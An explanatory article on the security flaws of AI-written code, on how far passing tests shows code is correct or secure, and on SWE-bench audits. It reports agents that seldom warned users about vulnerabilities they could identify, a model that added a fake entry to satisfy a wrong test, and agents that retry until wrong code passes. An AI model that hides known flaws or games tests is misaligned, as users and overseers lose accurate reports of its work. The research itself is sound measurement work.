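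Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. The researchers had no records of the underlying bugs, so they can't say whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier work. That figure doesn't show how often AI-labelled pull requests were later undone themselves, so it is little evidence of the quality of AI-written code.

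Human review also declined. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. A developer's AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI, pull requests with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it.

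He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor. It found that development sped up for a while but the code became more complex in the long term. More complex code is harder to check, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

#### Why reverts miss security flaws

Developers revert a change when they notice it causes trouble, but a security flaw may cause none until someone exploits it. If the company had merged `last_lines`, the function would have shown the right log lines to every honest user. The Django password check from the previous section, which leaked usernames through its timing, would also have seemed to work. Neither flaw would have led to a revert or a quick bug fix.

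Even when developers find a vulnerability, they often patch the feature instead of removing it, because other code depends on it. The patch would count as one more bug fix, perhaps months after the 14-day window had closed. With fewer people reading the code, the company may also be less likely to find such flaws.

The number of vulnerabilities can also grow while the rate stays flat. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times. If the share containing a hidden vulnerability stayed the same, the company would be adding 3.1 times as many vulnerabilities each month.

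### Tracing published vulnerabilities

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, uses four main steps to trace known vulnerabilities back to whoever wrote the code.

1. It collects published security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from.
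3. It searches that earlier commit for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools.
4. If it finds one, a language model studies the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether the AI-written commit really caused it.

`git blame` sometimes points to the wrong commit, such as one that only moved the faulty line, and Vibe Security Radar acknowledges that its model may get borderline cases wrong.

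One vulnerability on the list, CVE-2026-22171, resembles the flaw in `last_lines`. It was in OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI agent to chat services, including the workplace app Feishu. When OpenClaw downloaded a picture or other file from Feishu, it put an identifier supplied by Feishu in the name of a temporary file. It didn't check the identifier, so one containing `../` could lead out of the temporary folder. An attacker who controlled the identifiers could write files anywhere OpenClaw had permission to. Ordinary identifiers would have worked, so a test that downloaded a normal picture would have passed. The tracker attributes the faulty code to Claude Code, based on a signature and a language model's judgment. The attack described in the tracker's entry is hypothetical.

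By 24 March 2026 the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them rated high or critical. It had scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them, or about 11,200. The 78 vulnerabilities are 0.7% of those.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound, not a ratio. The lab had found no trace of AI in the remaining cases, which doesn't mean that people wrote the code. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. Most of the AI signatures are gone, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

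Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. But growing use of coding agents would produce such a rise even if their code were getting safer.

*LLMVul* cites an estimate that about 2% of commits in production repositories carry signs of AI. The 0.7% is lower, but that doesn't show that AI-written code is safer than human code, because advisories often concern code that is years old, from a time when agents wrote hardly any code. A fair test would take human and AI-written code of the same age, from similar projects, and count the vulnerabilities that people later found in each.

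The tracker also counts only vulnerabilities that AI tools introduce, but coding agents now write some of the fixes too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) therefore searches for signs of these agents in the commits that GitHub's reviewed security advisories refer to.

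## Why does working code leave security holes, and do instructions help?

Language models write insecure code partly because users don't ask for security, and partly because agents imitate insecure code they find in a project. But models also leave out defences they can describe correctly. A reminder to write secure code helps a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Planning for attacks before coding helps more, but still leaves many flaws. Security instructions can also make a model break the feature it was asked to write.

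### Requests that don't mention security

Most requests describe what the code should do for honest users. The description of `last_lines` mentions a log file and a number of lines, but not a visitor who types `../` into the file name. A model can therefore meet the description without considering an attacker.

Asking for secure code helps but doesn't solve the problem, so this can't be the whole explanation. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) told three agents to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. All three then wrote substantially more backends that were both working and secure.

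But models can write flawed code even when requests are detailed. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for secure production code and told them which weaknesses to avoid. The scanner Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs on average, and 12.7% passed their functional tests but were flagged anyway. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests, because the researchers chose tasks where Semgrep had already flagged models' code. Chen and colleagues also found many false alarms when they checked Semgrep's warnings by hand.

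Security reminders helped less in Ilya Kabanov's *Capability Without Security* (2026), which reran SusVibes with four newer models. According to the technology magazine Express Computer, telling the models to follow security best practices raised the share of working, secure solutions by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues had also found that hints did little for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same benchmark.

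### Flawed code in the training data

Models learn to program largely from public code, which contains both safe and unsafe ways of doing the same thing. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) points out that they learn both. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because testing it directly would require training similar models with and without the flawed code. Training that rewards code for passing functional tests could add to the problem, since those tests don't check security.

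The evidence that training can improve security is better. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that models given security training did better on SusVibes and BaxBench and kept their general coding ability, as measured by SWE-bench Verified. These results don't show where the models' insecure coding habits came from.

On SusVibes, the gap between functional and secure scores was also smaller for *SecureVibe* than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a more powerful model, but a smaller gap alone is weak evidence of better security. The gap is the functional score minus the secure score, so a model that solves only 30% of the tasks can't have a gap of more than 30 points, however insecure its code is.

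A model may also reproduce a flaw even when the fix was in its training data. Express Computer reports that Kabanov's models reproduced vulnerabilities that had been public well before the models were trained. This is consistent with Endor Labs' finding that models sometimes copy a fix from memory, because a model can recall some fixes and miss others.

The problem could get worse if developers publish insecure AI-written code and later models train on it. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists this kind of feedback loop among the risks.

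### Copying flaws from the project

An agent usually reads parts of a project before changing it, and often should follow its conventions. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents also copy vulnerabilities. They gave agents the same task several times and changed only how secure the project's other code was.

In the first experiment, agents wrote new backends for 96 tasks adapted from the work of von Arx and colleagues. The project came in three versions. Two already contained up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't need. These existing applications were secure in one version, and in the other they had the kinds of flaw that the new application might also have. Both versions passed the same functional tests. The third version had no existing applications.

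Compared with having no neighbours, the share of new applications that worked and were secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points with insecure neighbours and rose by 4.4 points with secure ones. So agents copy secure patterns too. Each agent's score in each condition comes from 288 runs, so chance could explain a change of a few points for any single agent. But all three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones.

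The effect was much larger in the second experiment, which used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers took a known memory vulnerability, removed the code around the fix, and asked the agent to write the missing part. The request described what the code should do but didn't mention the vulnerability. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. The researchers tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the original vulnerability.

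One task came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds a file's path by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of its folder. To be safe, the code needs a bounds check, which makes sure that it writes only to the memory reserved for the path. Another source file in OpenSC does almost the same thing for a different type of card, and it had the check in one version of the project but not in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that source file in both versions and included the check only when that file had it.

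Across the 20 tasks, Sol's code passed 91% of the time in the secure projects and 42% in the insecure ones. The difference averaged 35.4 points across the five agents. This overstates the harm from insecure code alone, because part of the difference must come from the help that secure code gives, and there was no neutral version to separate the two effects. The researchers also picked tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project, so the result doesn't apply to features with no obvious code to copy. And they counted code as functional if the project compiled, a much weaker standard than passing functional tests.

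Instructions changed how much the agents copied:

| Instruction added to the C and C++ tasks | Difference between secure and insecure projects, by agent |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

The common instruction to follow the project's style made the agents more likely to copy flaws. The warning about bugs reduced copying, but in the backend experiment it also made secure neighbouring code less helpful than it was under the style instruction. With the warning, the agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling good examples from bad. The security reminder raised Sol's score in the insecure projects from 42% to 68%, a far larger gain than any Kabanov found on SusVibes. Each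 C or C++ task had one small gap to fill and one likely mistake, which may have made the reminder easier to apply.

Insecure neighbouring code had little effect when its flaws were of a kind that the new application couldn't have. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than just writing worse code whenever the code around them is bad. Sun and colleagues warn that if a project accepts the copied flaws, later agents may copy them in turn, but each of their experiments covers only one round of changes.

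### Knowing the defence and leaving it out

Agents can often find the flaw in their own code when asked. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable code that three agents had written in the insecure C and C++ projects and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. In a separate copy of the same conversation, they asked why it had written the code that way. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average, and in 76.5% they said they had followed similar code with the same kind of flaw.

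Unless asked, the agents seldom mentioned the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

These answers don't prove that the agents knew about the flaw while writing the code. The question itself prompts an agent to look for bugs, and the researchers asked only agents whose code was vulnerable, so it's unclear how often the agents would also have reported bugs in sound code. The agents may also have made up their explanations afterwards, but the experiment supports those explanations, because changing the other code changed what the agents wrote.

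Kabanov's study has more direct evidence. Express Computer reports that in several cases, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote vulnerable code anyway. The model therefore had the relevant knowledge before it began to code, but a few audited cases don't show how many vulnerabilities arise this way.

#### Does a model's confidence help?

If models could identify which of their programs were insecure, developers could concentrate on checking those. Siddiq and colleagues tested this on 36,000 short Python programs written by three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. In one method, they asked the model how likely its program was to be secure. They compared the model's confidence with the results of functional tests and exploits.

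A model is well calibrated if the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure are secure about 80% of the time. To measure this, the study sorted programs into ten groups by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by group size. A model that always reports 100% confidence but is right only 20% of the time has a calibration error of 0.8.

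The models were generally overconfident. They were even worse at judging whether their code worked than whether it was secure. Their confidence was also less reliable on tasks from larger projects, where developers would most need to rely on it.

Part of the measured overconfidence may come from the scoring. When the researchers asked the model about security, they told it to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but they counted code that failed those tests as insecure. A model could correctly judge that a program had no vulnerability and still be scored as wrong because the program didn't work. Removing broken programs before the security check improved calibration on the short tasks.

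Siddiq and colleagues also sent code back for repair when confidence was low. This fixed few vulnerabilities and often broke working features. The models rarely made fixes that required replacing an unsafe function with a safe one, such as loading data with Python's `json` instead of `pickle`, which can run an attacker's code. All three models are weaker than the best current ones, so the exact results may be out of date.

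### Planning, review and longer reasoning

Kabanov gave 200 SusVibes tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, paid for the study but says in *Capability Isn't Enough. Security Matters* that Kabanov's organisation kept full control over the design and conclusions.

The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, but most of that code was insecure. Checkmarx's *Risk, Return, and Remediation* gives the rate of working, secure code as 24% to 36%. If both figures are shares of all tasks, between 57% and 75% of the working code was insecure, depending on which scores belong to the same model. Checkmarx elsewhere describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which would make 64% to 76% of it insecure.

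Express Computer reports that the share of working code rose from 44–61% a generation earlier while the secure share "stayed flat". The claim about security is doubtful. The 44–61% range matches the SusVibes preprint's scores for Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses, where the secure scores were only 6.0% and 10.5%. If Express Computer was comparing against those scores, the secure share more than doubled, as it did in Endor Labs' results.

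The study also compared ways to improve the code. When the models mapped out possible threats before coding, the share of working, secure solutions rose to 43–49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. According to Checkmarx, the full procedure uses four to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as writing the code alone. Setting the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

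Most of the gain therefore came from planning. The review added only about 4 to 7 points, although the agents in the C and C++ experiment had found most of their own vulnerabilities when asked. After finding a flaw, the model must still fix it without breaking anything else. About half of the security problems that the study flagged were false alarms, so a model or developer who acts on every warning will make many needless changes.

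### When a defence breaks the feature

A website's response to a browser begins with headers, which are lines of information such as the language of the page. Line breaks separate the headers. If a program copies a visitor's text into a header without checking it, the visitor can include a line break and add headers of their own. CWE lists this flaw as CWE-113, response splitting.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe a task in which a JavaScript function must store values supplied by a user in a header. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote versions with three kinds of check:

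| Value supplied | No check | Only one language allowed | Only line breaks forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| `en-US` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `en-US, en;q=0.9` | Accepts | Rejects a valid value | Accepts |
| `en-US`, a line break and an extra header | Accepts the attack | Rejects | Rejects |

When the model received only the task, it left out the check, and all five of its attempts had the flaw. The researchers then added descriptions of possibly relevant weaknesses to the request, and the model blocked the attack by accepting only a single language code. But the second value in the table is an ordinary list, which means that the user prefers American English and will also accept other English. Four of the five attempts rejected such lists and failed the functional tests. The third version, which forbids only the characters that make the attack possible, passes both kinds of test.

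A much stronger model showed the same trade-off. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 short tasks five times each with a prompt that stressed functionality, then five times each with one that asked for functional and secure code. The second prompt raised the share of attempts that passed the security tests from 87.1% to 91.2%, but lowered the share that passed the functional tests from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that passed both rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%, or three more attempts out of 240.

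With the security prompt, the share of working code that was insecure fell from about 8% to 1%, but much of the improvement came from programs that no longer worked. That measure alone overstates the prompt's benefit, so comparisons of security instructions also need the share of tasks for which the code is both working and secure.

#### Testing both sides

SecGent, a system built by Al Mamun and Uddin, tries to improve security without losing functions. It works as follows.

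1. A language model imagines an insecure solution to the task. SecGent uses this to search the CWE catalogue, because the request itself often contains none of the words that would lead to the right weakness.
2. Before any code exists, a testing agent writes a functional test and a security test, using the five most relevant catalogue entries.
3. A coding agent gets the task and the same entries, but not the tests, and writes the program.
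4. If a test fails, the coding agent can try up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes one of the failed tests pass without making the other fail.

On 119 short tasks, Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both working and secure 81.2% of the time on its own and 92.1% of the time with SecGent. The rate with SecGent was 89.4% without the repair step, so most of the gain came from giving the model suitable information about weaknesses and telling it to preserve the required behaviour.

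Across all five models, 71 of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept turned a broken or insecure program into a working, secure one. In 66 of those cases the original program hadn't worked, and in the other 5 the repair fixed only security. Another 11 repairs damaged good programs, often because the generated test was wrong. One test wrongly required a function that lists a folder's contents to include the folder's own name. The function correctly left the name out, so the model changed it to add a made-up entry.

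#### Optimised prompts

SecureForge, built by Einstein and colleagues, searches for better general instructions instead of giving the model advice on each task. It first collects ordinary programming requests that lead a model to write code that Semgrep flags. It then rewords them repeatedly to get a larger and more varied set, favouring versions that often cause flaws. A new wording always replaces the current one if it causes flaws more often, and it may still do so if it causes them less often. For example, a wording that leads to flaws 20% of the time has a one-in-two chance of replacing one that does so 40% of the time.

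Finally, an optimiser called GEPA tries out system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A language model revises the prompts based on Semgrep's warnings, and GEPA builds on the versions that work best. The resulting prompts reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%. On real requests from users of coding agents, they also raised the rate of code that passed its tests without a warning by up to 13.5%.

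Semgrep both guided the search and evaluated the results, so some of the improvement may come from code that avoids the patterns Semgrep recognises but is just as easy to attack. Running exploits against the programs would show how much of the gain is real.

It's also unclear whether the prompts would help in other programming languages, because SecureForge's tests used Semgrep's rules for Python. When Al Mamun and Uddin used GEPA to optimise a prompt for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model did better in Python but produced working, secure Go code 79% less often than with a plain request. The optimised prompt gave detailed advice for Python, C and JavaScript and none for Go. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only nine Go tasks, but the model failed some tasks that it had solved without the prompt.

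## How much should a passing result raise confidence?

Passing its tests makes code more likely to be correct, but how much more likely depends on how often the tests also accept wrong code. For the agent that led SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, passing raises the chance that a patch is correct from about 62% to about 79%. A weaker agent's patch that passes the same tests is less likely to be correct than the leading agent's. Passing may provide no evidence that code is secure, and published benchmark scores aren't enough to tell whether it does.

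### From counts to a formula

The calculation needs three rates:

- *q* is the share of the agent's patches that are correct.
- *a* is the rate at which the tests accept correct patches.
- *b* is the rate at which the tests accept wrong patches.

Correct patches that pass make up *qa* of the total, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − *q*)*b*. The chance that a passing patch is correct is therefore

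*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

For example, Yu and colleagues report in SWE-ABS that the top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, passed the original tests on 394 of 500 tasks, and that 311 of those patches also passed the stronger tests. If those 311 are correct and the other 189 are wrong, then *q* is 62.2% and *a* is 100%. Of the 189 wrong patches, 83 passed the original tests, so *b* is 44%, and the formula gives 79%.

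That is 311 divided by 394, so the formula is unnecessary for an agent that has already been audited. It is useful for separating the agent's ability from the quality of the tests. Before testing, the odds that one of TRAE's patches is correct are 311 to 189, or about 1.6 to 1. A pass always multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*, which is about 2.3 here, so they rise to 311 to 83, or about 3.7 to 1. If the tests had accepted only 5% of wrong patches, a pass would have multiplied the odds by 20 and raised the chance of correctness to 97%.

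The 44% assumes that the 106 patches that failed the original tests and the 83 that failed only the stronger tests are all wrong, and that the other 311 are all correct. If 20 of the 83 were correct, *b* would be 63/169, or 37%. If instead 20 of the 311 were wrong, *b* would be 103/209, or 49%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as wrong. Wang and colleagues counted only clear errors and estimated that 97 of 877 passing patches were wrong. The three tools in their study made 1,500 attempts, so on the same assumptions the tests accepted 97 of 720 wrong patches, or 13%. By that standard, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about seven.

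### The same tests and a weaker agent

The table below keeps *a* at 100% and *b* at 44% and changes only the agent.

| Share of patches that are correct (*q*) | Share that pass | Chance that a passing patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 62% | 79% | 79% |
| 30% | 61% | 49% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |

A weaker agent produces more wrong patches, so a larger share of its patches that pass the tests are wrong. For the same reason, a pass on a task that an agent usually gets wrong deserves more suspicion than a pass on a routine one.

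The bottom rows exaggerate the effect, because *b* is unlikely to stay at 44% for a very weak agent. If it did, an agent that never wrote a correct patch would still score 44%. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this benchmark in 2024, so the tests can't have accepted more than about a third of its wrong patches. Weak models probably make cruder mistakes, which are easier to catch.

Even strong agents differ in *b*. On the same assumptions, the figures from Yu and colleagues give 35% for Live-SWE-agent, 44% for TRAE, and 36% for all 30 agents together. One reason is that test quality differs between tasks. The stronger tests caught nothing new in about half of the tasks, so an agent's *b* depends partly on which tasks it gets wrong.

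### Tests that reject correct code

The assumption that *a* is 100% is false, because audits of the tests have found many that reject good code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers found a valid patch on only 1 of the 27 issues where they checked failures, but maintainers ask for more than correctness.

The best-known audit is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

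In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. In one, a user requests that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The human developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. The name isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test can check what it does.

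In another 26 tasks the tests were too wide, OpenAI's term for tests that check more than the issue asks for. For example, one pull request in sympy fixed three separate problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The last 7 tasks had various other flaws.

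OpenAI's figure of 59.4% for flawed tests mostly reflects tests that fail correct patches, not tests that let wrong code through. Narrow and wide tests, which both fail correct patches, together account for 75 of the 82 flawed tasks. The audit therefore shows that *a* in the formula is below 100%, but it provides almost no evidence about *b*.

#### Why 138 tasks give no rate for the benchmark

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model often failed them, and tests that reject correct solutions can cause those failures. The sample therefore contains far more of these faulty tests than a random sample would. Wu and colleagues make this point and add that estimating a rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample. News reports have missed the distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave the 59.4% as a share of all the benchmark's tasks.

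If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed, which is higher than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had previously estimated. The audit doesn't give an upper limit, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks.

The selection also tends to exclude tasks with weak tests, which matters more for false acceptance. If a task's tests accepted almost any patch, o3 would have passed nearly every time and the task would never have entered the sample. Auditing failures is therefore a very poor way to find weak tests, though it works well for finding strict ones.

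OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1. A pass on such a task is better evidence of memory than of skill. A model that remembers the human solution can pass tests that another model's equally good patch would fail, so *a* depends on the agent as well as on the tests.

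#### An estimate for all 500 tasks

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for every task and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks already classified using earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of the too-strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Most of the 206 were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

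The models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. In one of them, a Django form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. A fix only has to stop the crash to resolve the issue, but the test passes only if the form returns the exact text "0-0-0". The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks are harder, but the gap between flagged and unflagged tasks of similar difficulty was still more than 50 percentage points.

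Low scores on flagged tasks don't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 failed patches that had broken nothing else. The new tests still had to fail on the original faulty code and pass on both the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Looser tests will always let more patches through, so the researchers needed a comparison. They had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers read had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong in the same way. The model also made at least one test too loose, which would accept any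 absolute file path that names the program pylint, even a false one. The 61% is therefore a fairly generous upper limit on the share of these patches that are correct.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, the 30 agents would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45. If TRAE gained 45, it would have 356 correct patches. The original tests accepted 311 of those, so *a* would be 87%. The other 144 patches would be wrong, and the tests accepted 83 of them, so *b* would rise to 58%.

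The chance that a passing patch is correct stays at 79%, because these changes affect only the patches that failed. But the share of all patches that are correct rises from 62% to 71%, so a pass raises confidence by 8 percentage points instead of 17. A failure would also be poor evidence of a mistake, since 45 of the 106 failed patches (42%) would be correct.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and models' failed attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks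 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

Again, most of the faults cause correct code to fail. The tests demand unstated details, the description leaves out something the tests require, or the description points the model towards the wrong behaviour. Only one of the four categories, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete code pass. By the agents' count, it was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, or about 30 of the 200 broken tasks in the first review. By the engineers' count, it was the main fault in 9.4%, or about 69 of the 249 in the second.

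These figures probably understate false acceptance. The filter relies on failed attempts, so it is more likely to find strict tests than weak ones, and the reviewers never saw the 445 tasks that it let through. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for Pro, and in 65% of the tasks they sampled, these rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. A task can fail that check without being "broken", since one slightly wrong patch is enough.

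A smaller audit also points to weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and reports that the most common fault in the tests was leniency. For example, one task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Random sampling is the right way to estimate a rate, but one person did this audit with one model, so the result needs checking.

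People usually investigate surprising failures but not passes, so they are more likely to notice when a test rejects correct work than when it accepts wrong work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a set of tasks in which agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own grading programs. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The count includes only the defects that were found, so the true balance could be quite different.

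A direct way to look for false acceptance is to submit code known to be incomplete. *Veritas* (2026) did this with DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with hand-written checks for each task. In 36 of the 106 tasks examined, the reference patch still got full marks with one part removed, so hand-written tests can have large gaps too. But this 34% can't serve as *b*, because it is a share of tasks and agents may seldom leave out the same parts.

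A single rate for all errors cannot supply *a* or *b* either. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Calculating *a* and *b* would require separate counts of wrong code that passed and correct code that failed. It would also require the right denominators, since *b* is a share of wrong patches, not of all attempts.

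The newest version of the benchmark has fewer of these faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that its developers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. For every rewritten description, a second engineer solved the task from the text alone, which is a good check against false rejection. The best agents now pass up to 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. That score alone could come from almost perfect code or from tests that accept almost anything, because a pass rate depends on *q*, *a* and *b* together.

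### When a pass is uninformative

The formula works for any property of code, including security. Let *q* now be the share of an agent's code that is secure, *a* the rate at which secure code passes the functional tests, and *b* the rate at which insecure code passes them. If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out, and the chance that passing code is secure is still *q*, the same as before the tests.

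For example, all three tests of `last_lines` open `app.log`, so a version that checks file names and one that doesn't will both pass. If half of the versions a model writes have the check, half of those that pass will have it too.

A pass can lower the chance that code is secure, because defences sometimes break features. In the header task from the previous section, unprotected versions accepted every valid value, while four out of five protected versions rejected some. If five unprotected versions all pass and only one of five protected versions does, half of the ten programs are secure, but only one of the six that pass is secure.

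A pass could instead be mild evidence of security, because a model that understands a task well may be more likely both to make the code work and to protect it. Measuring which of these effects is stronger requires counting the secure and insecure programs both among those that pass the functional tests and among those that fail.

Security benchmarks usually publish only the first two. Endor Labs' results for Claude Fable 5.1 on SusVibes, for instance, imply these counts for about 179 tasks:

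| | Secure | Insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the functional tests | 67 | 89 | 156 |
| Fails the functional tests | Unknown | Unknown | 23 |

The top row shows that 43% of the working code is secure, which is what someone about to use that code most needs to know. But it doesn't show whether code that passes is more likely to be secure, because that also depends on how many of the 23 failed programs were secure. If none were, 37% of all the programs would be secure, and a pass would raise the chance that a program is secure to 43%. If 10 were, a pass would leave that chance unchanged. If all 23 were, the overall share would be 50%, and a pass would lower the chance to 43%.

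The range is wider for agents that fail more often. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 failed the functional tests on 43% of tasks, so the secure share of all its code could be from 12% to 55%.

Running the existing security tests on the failed programs wouldn't necessarily show whether they are secure. The security tests in SusVibes fail when the whole feature is missing, so a program that does nothing can count as insecure even with nothing to attack. Tests that use exploits tend to have the opposite problem, since a server that never starts can count as secure because no attack can succeed against it. In both cases, the result would depend more on the scoring rule than on the code. A fair comparison would use only programs that run well enough to be attacked, and would record separately the cases where the security test gave no result.

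A study of whether passing tests is evidence of security would have to compare programs written by the same model for the same task. Easy tasks may produce code that is more likely both to work and to be secure. If so, pooling easy and hard tasks would make a pass look like evidence of security even if, within each task, secure and insecure programs passed equally often.

A simpler experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take working programs, make a copy of each that differs only by one security flaw, and run the project's functional tests on both. If the tests accept both versions equally often, passing them is no evidence about whether the flaw is present. SusVibes contains such pairs, but it includes only tasks where both versions pass, so it can't show how often ordinary functional tests would catch a security flaw by accident.

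## What happens when tests choose or train the code?

Passing tests is weaker evidence of quality when the tests also helped produce the code. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will pass the tests on many tasks with wrong code. When an agent revises its code to satisfy a visible test, the patches that now pass often fail hidden tests. When tests supply the reward in training, wrong code that passes gets the same reward as correct code. Experiments with small models have found little harm from rewarding wrong code so far, but they are weak evidence about the largest models.

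### Trying again until something passes

Suppose an agent makes up to 50 attempts at each task and submits the first one that passes. Each attempt has a probability *c* of being correct and a probability *w* of being wrong but passing anyway. If the tests accept all correct code, the share of submitted solutions that are correct is

*c* / (*c* + *w*)

This is the previous section's formula for a single patch, and it doesn't include the number of attempts. Making more attempts raises the chance that some patch will pass, without making a patch that passes any more trustworthy.

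For example, if *c* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.05, an attempt passes 6% of the time. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. The agent therefore seems to solve 95% of such tasks, but only one in six of its solutions is right. Retrying raises the share of tasks for which it submits a correct solution from 1% to about 16%, but it also raises the share for which it submits a wrong one from 5% to almost 80%.

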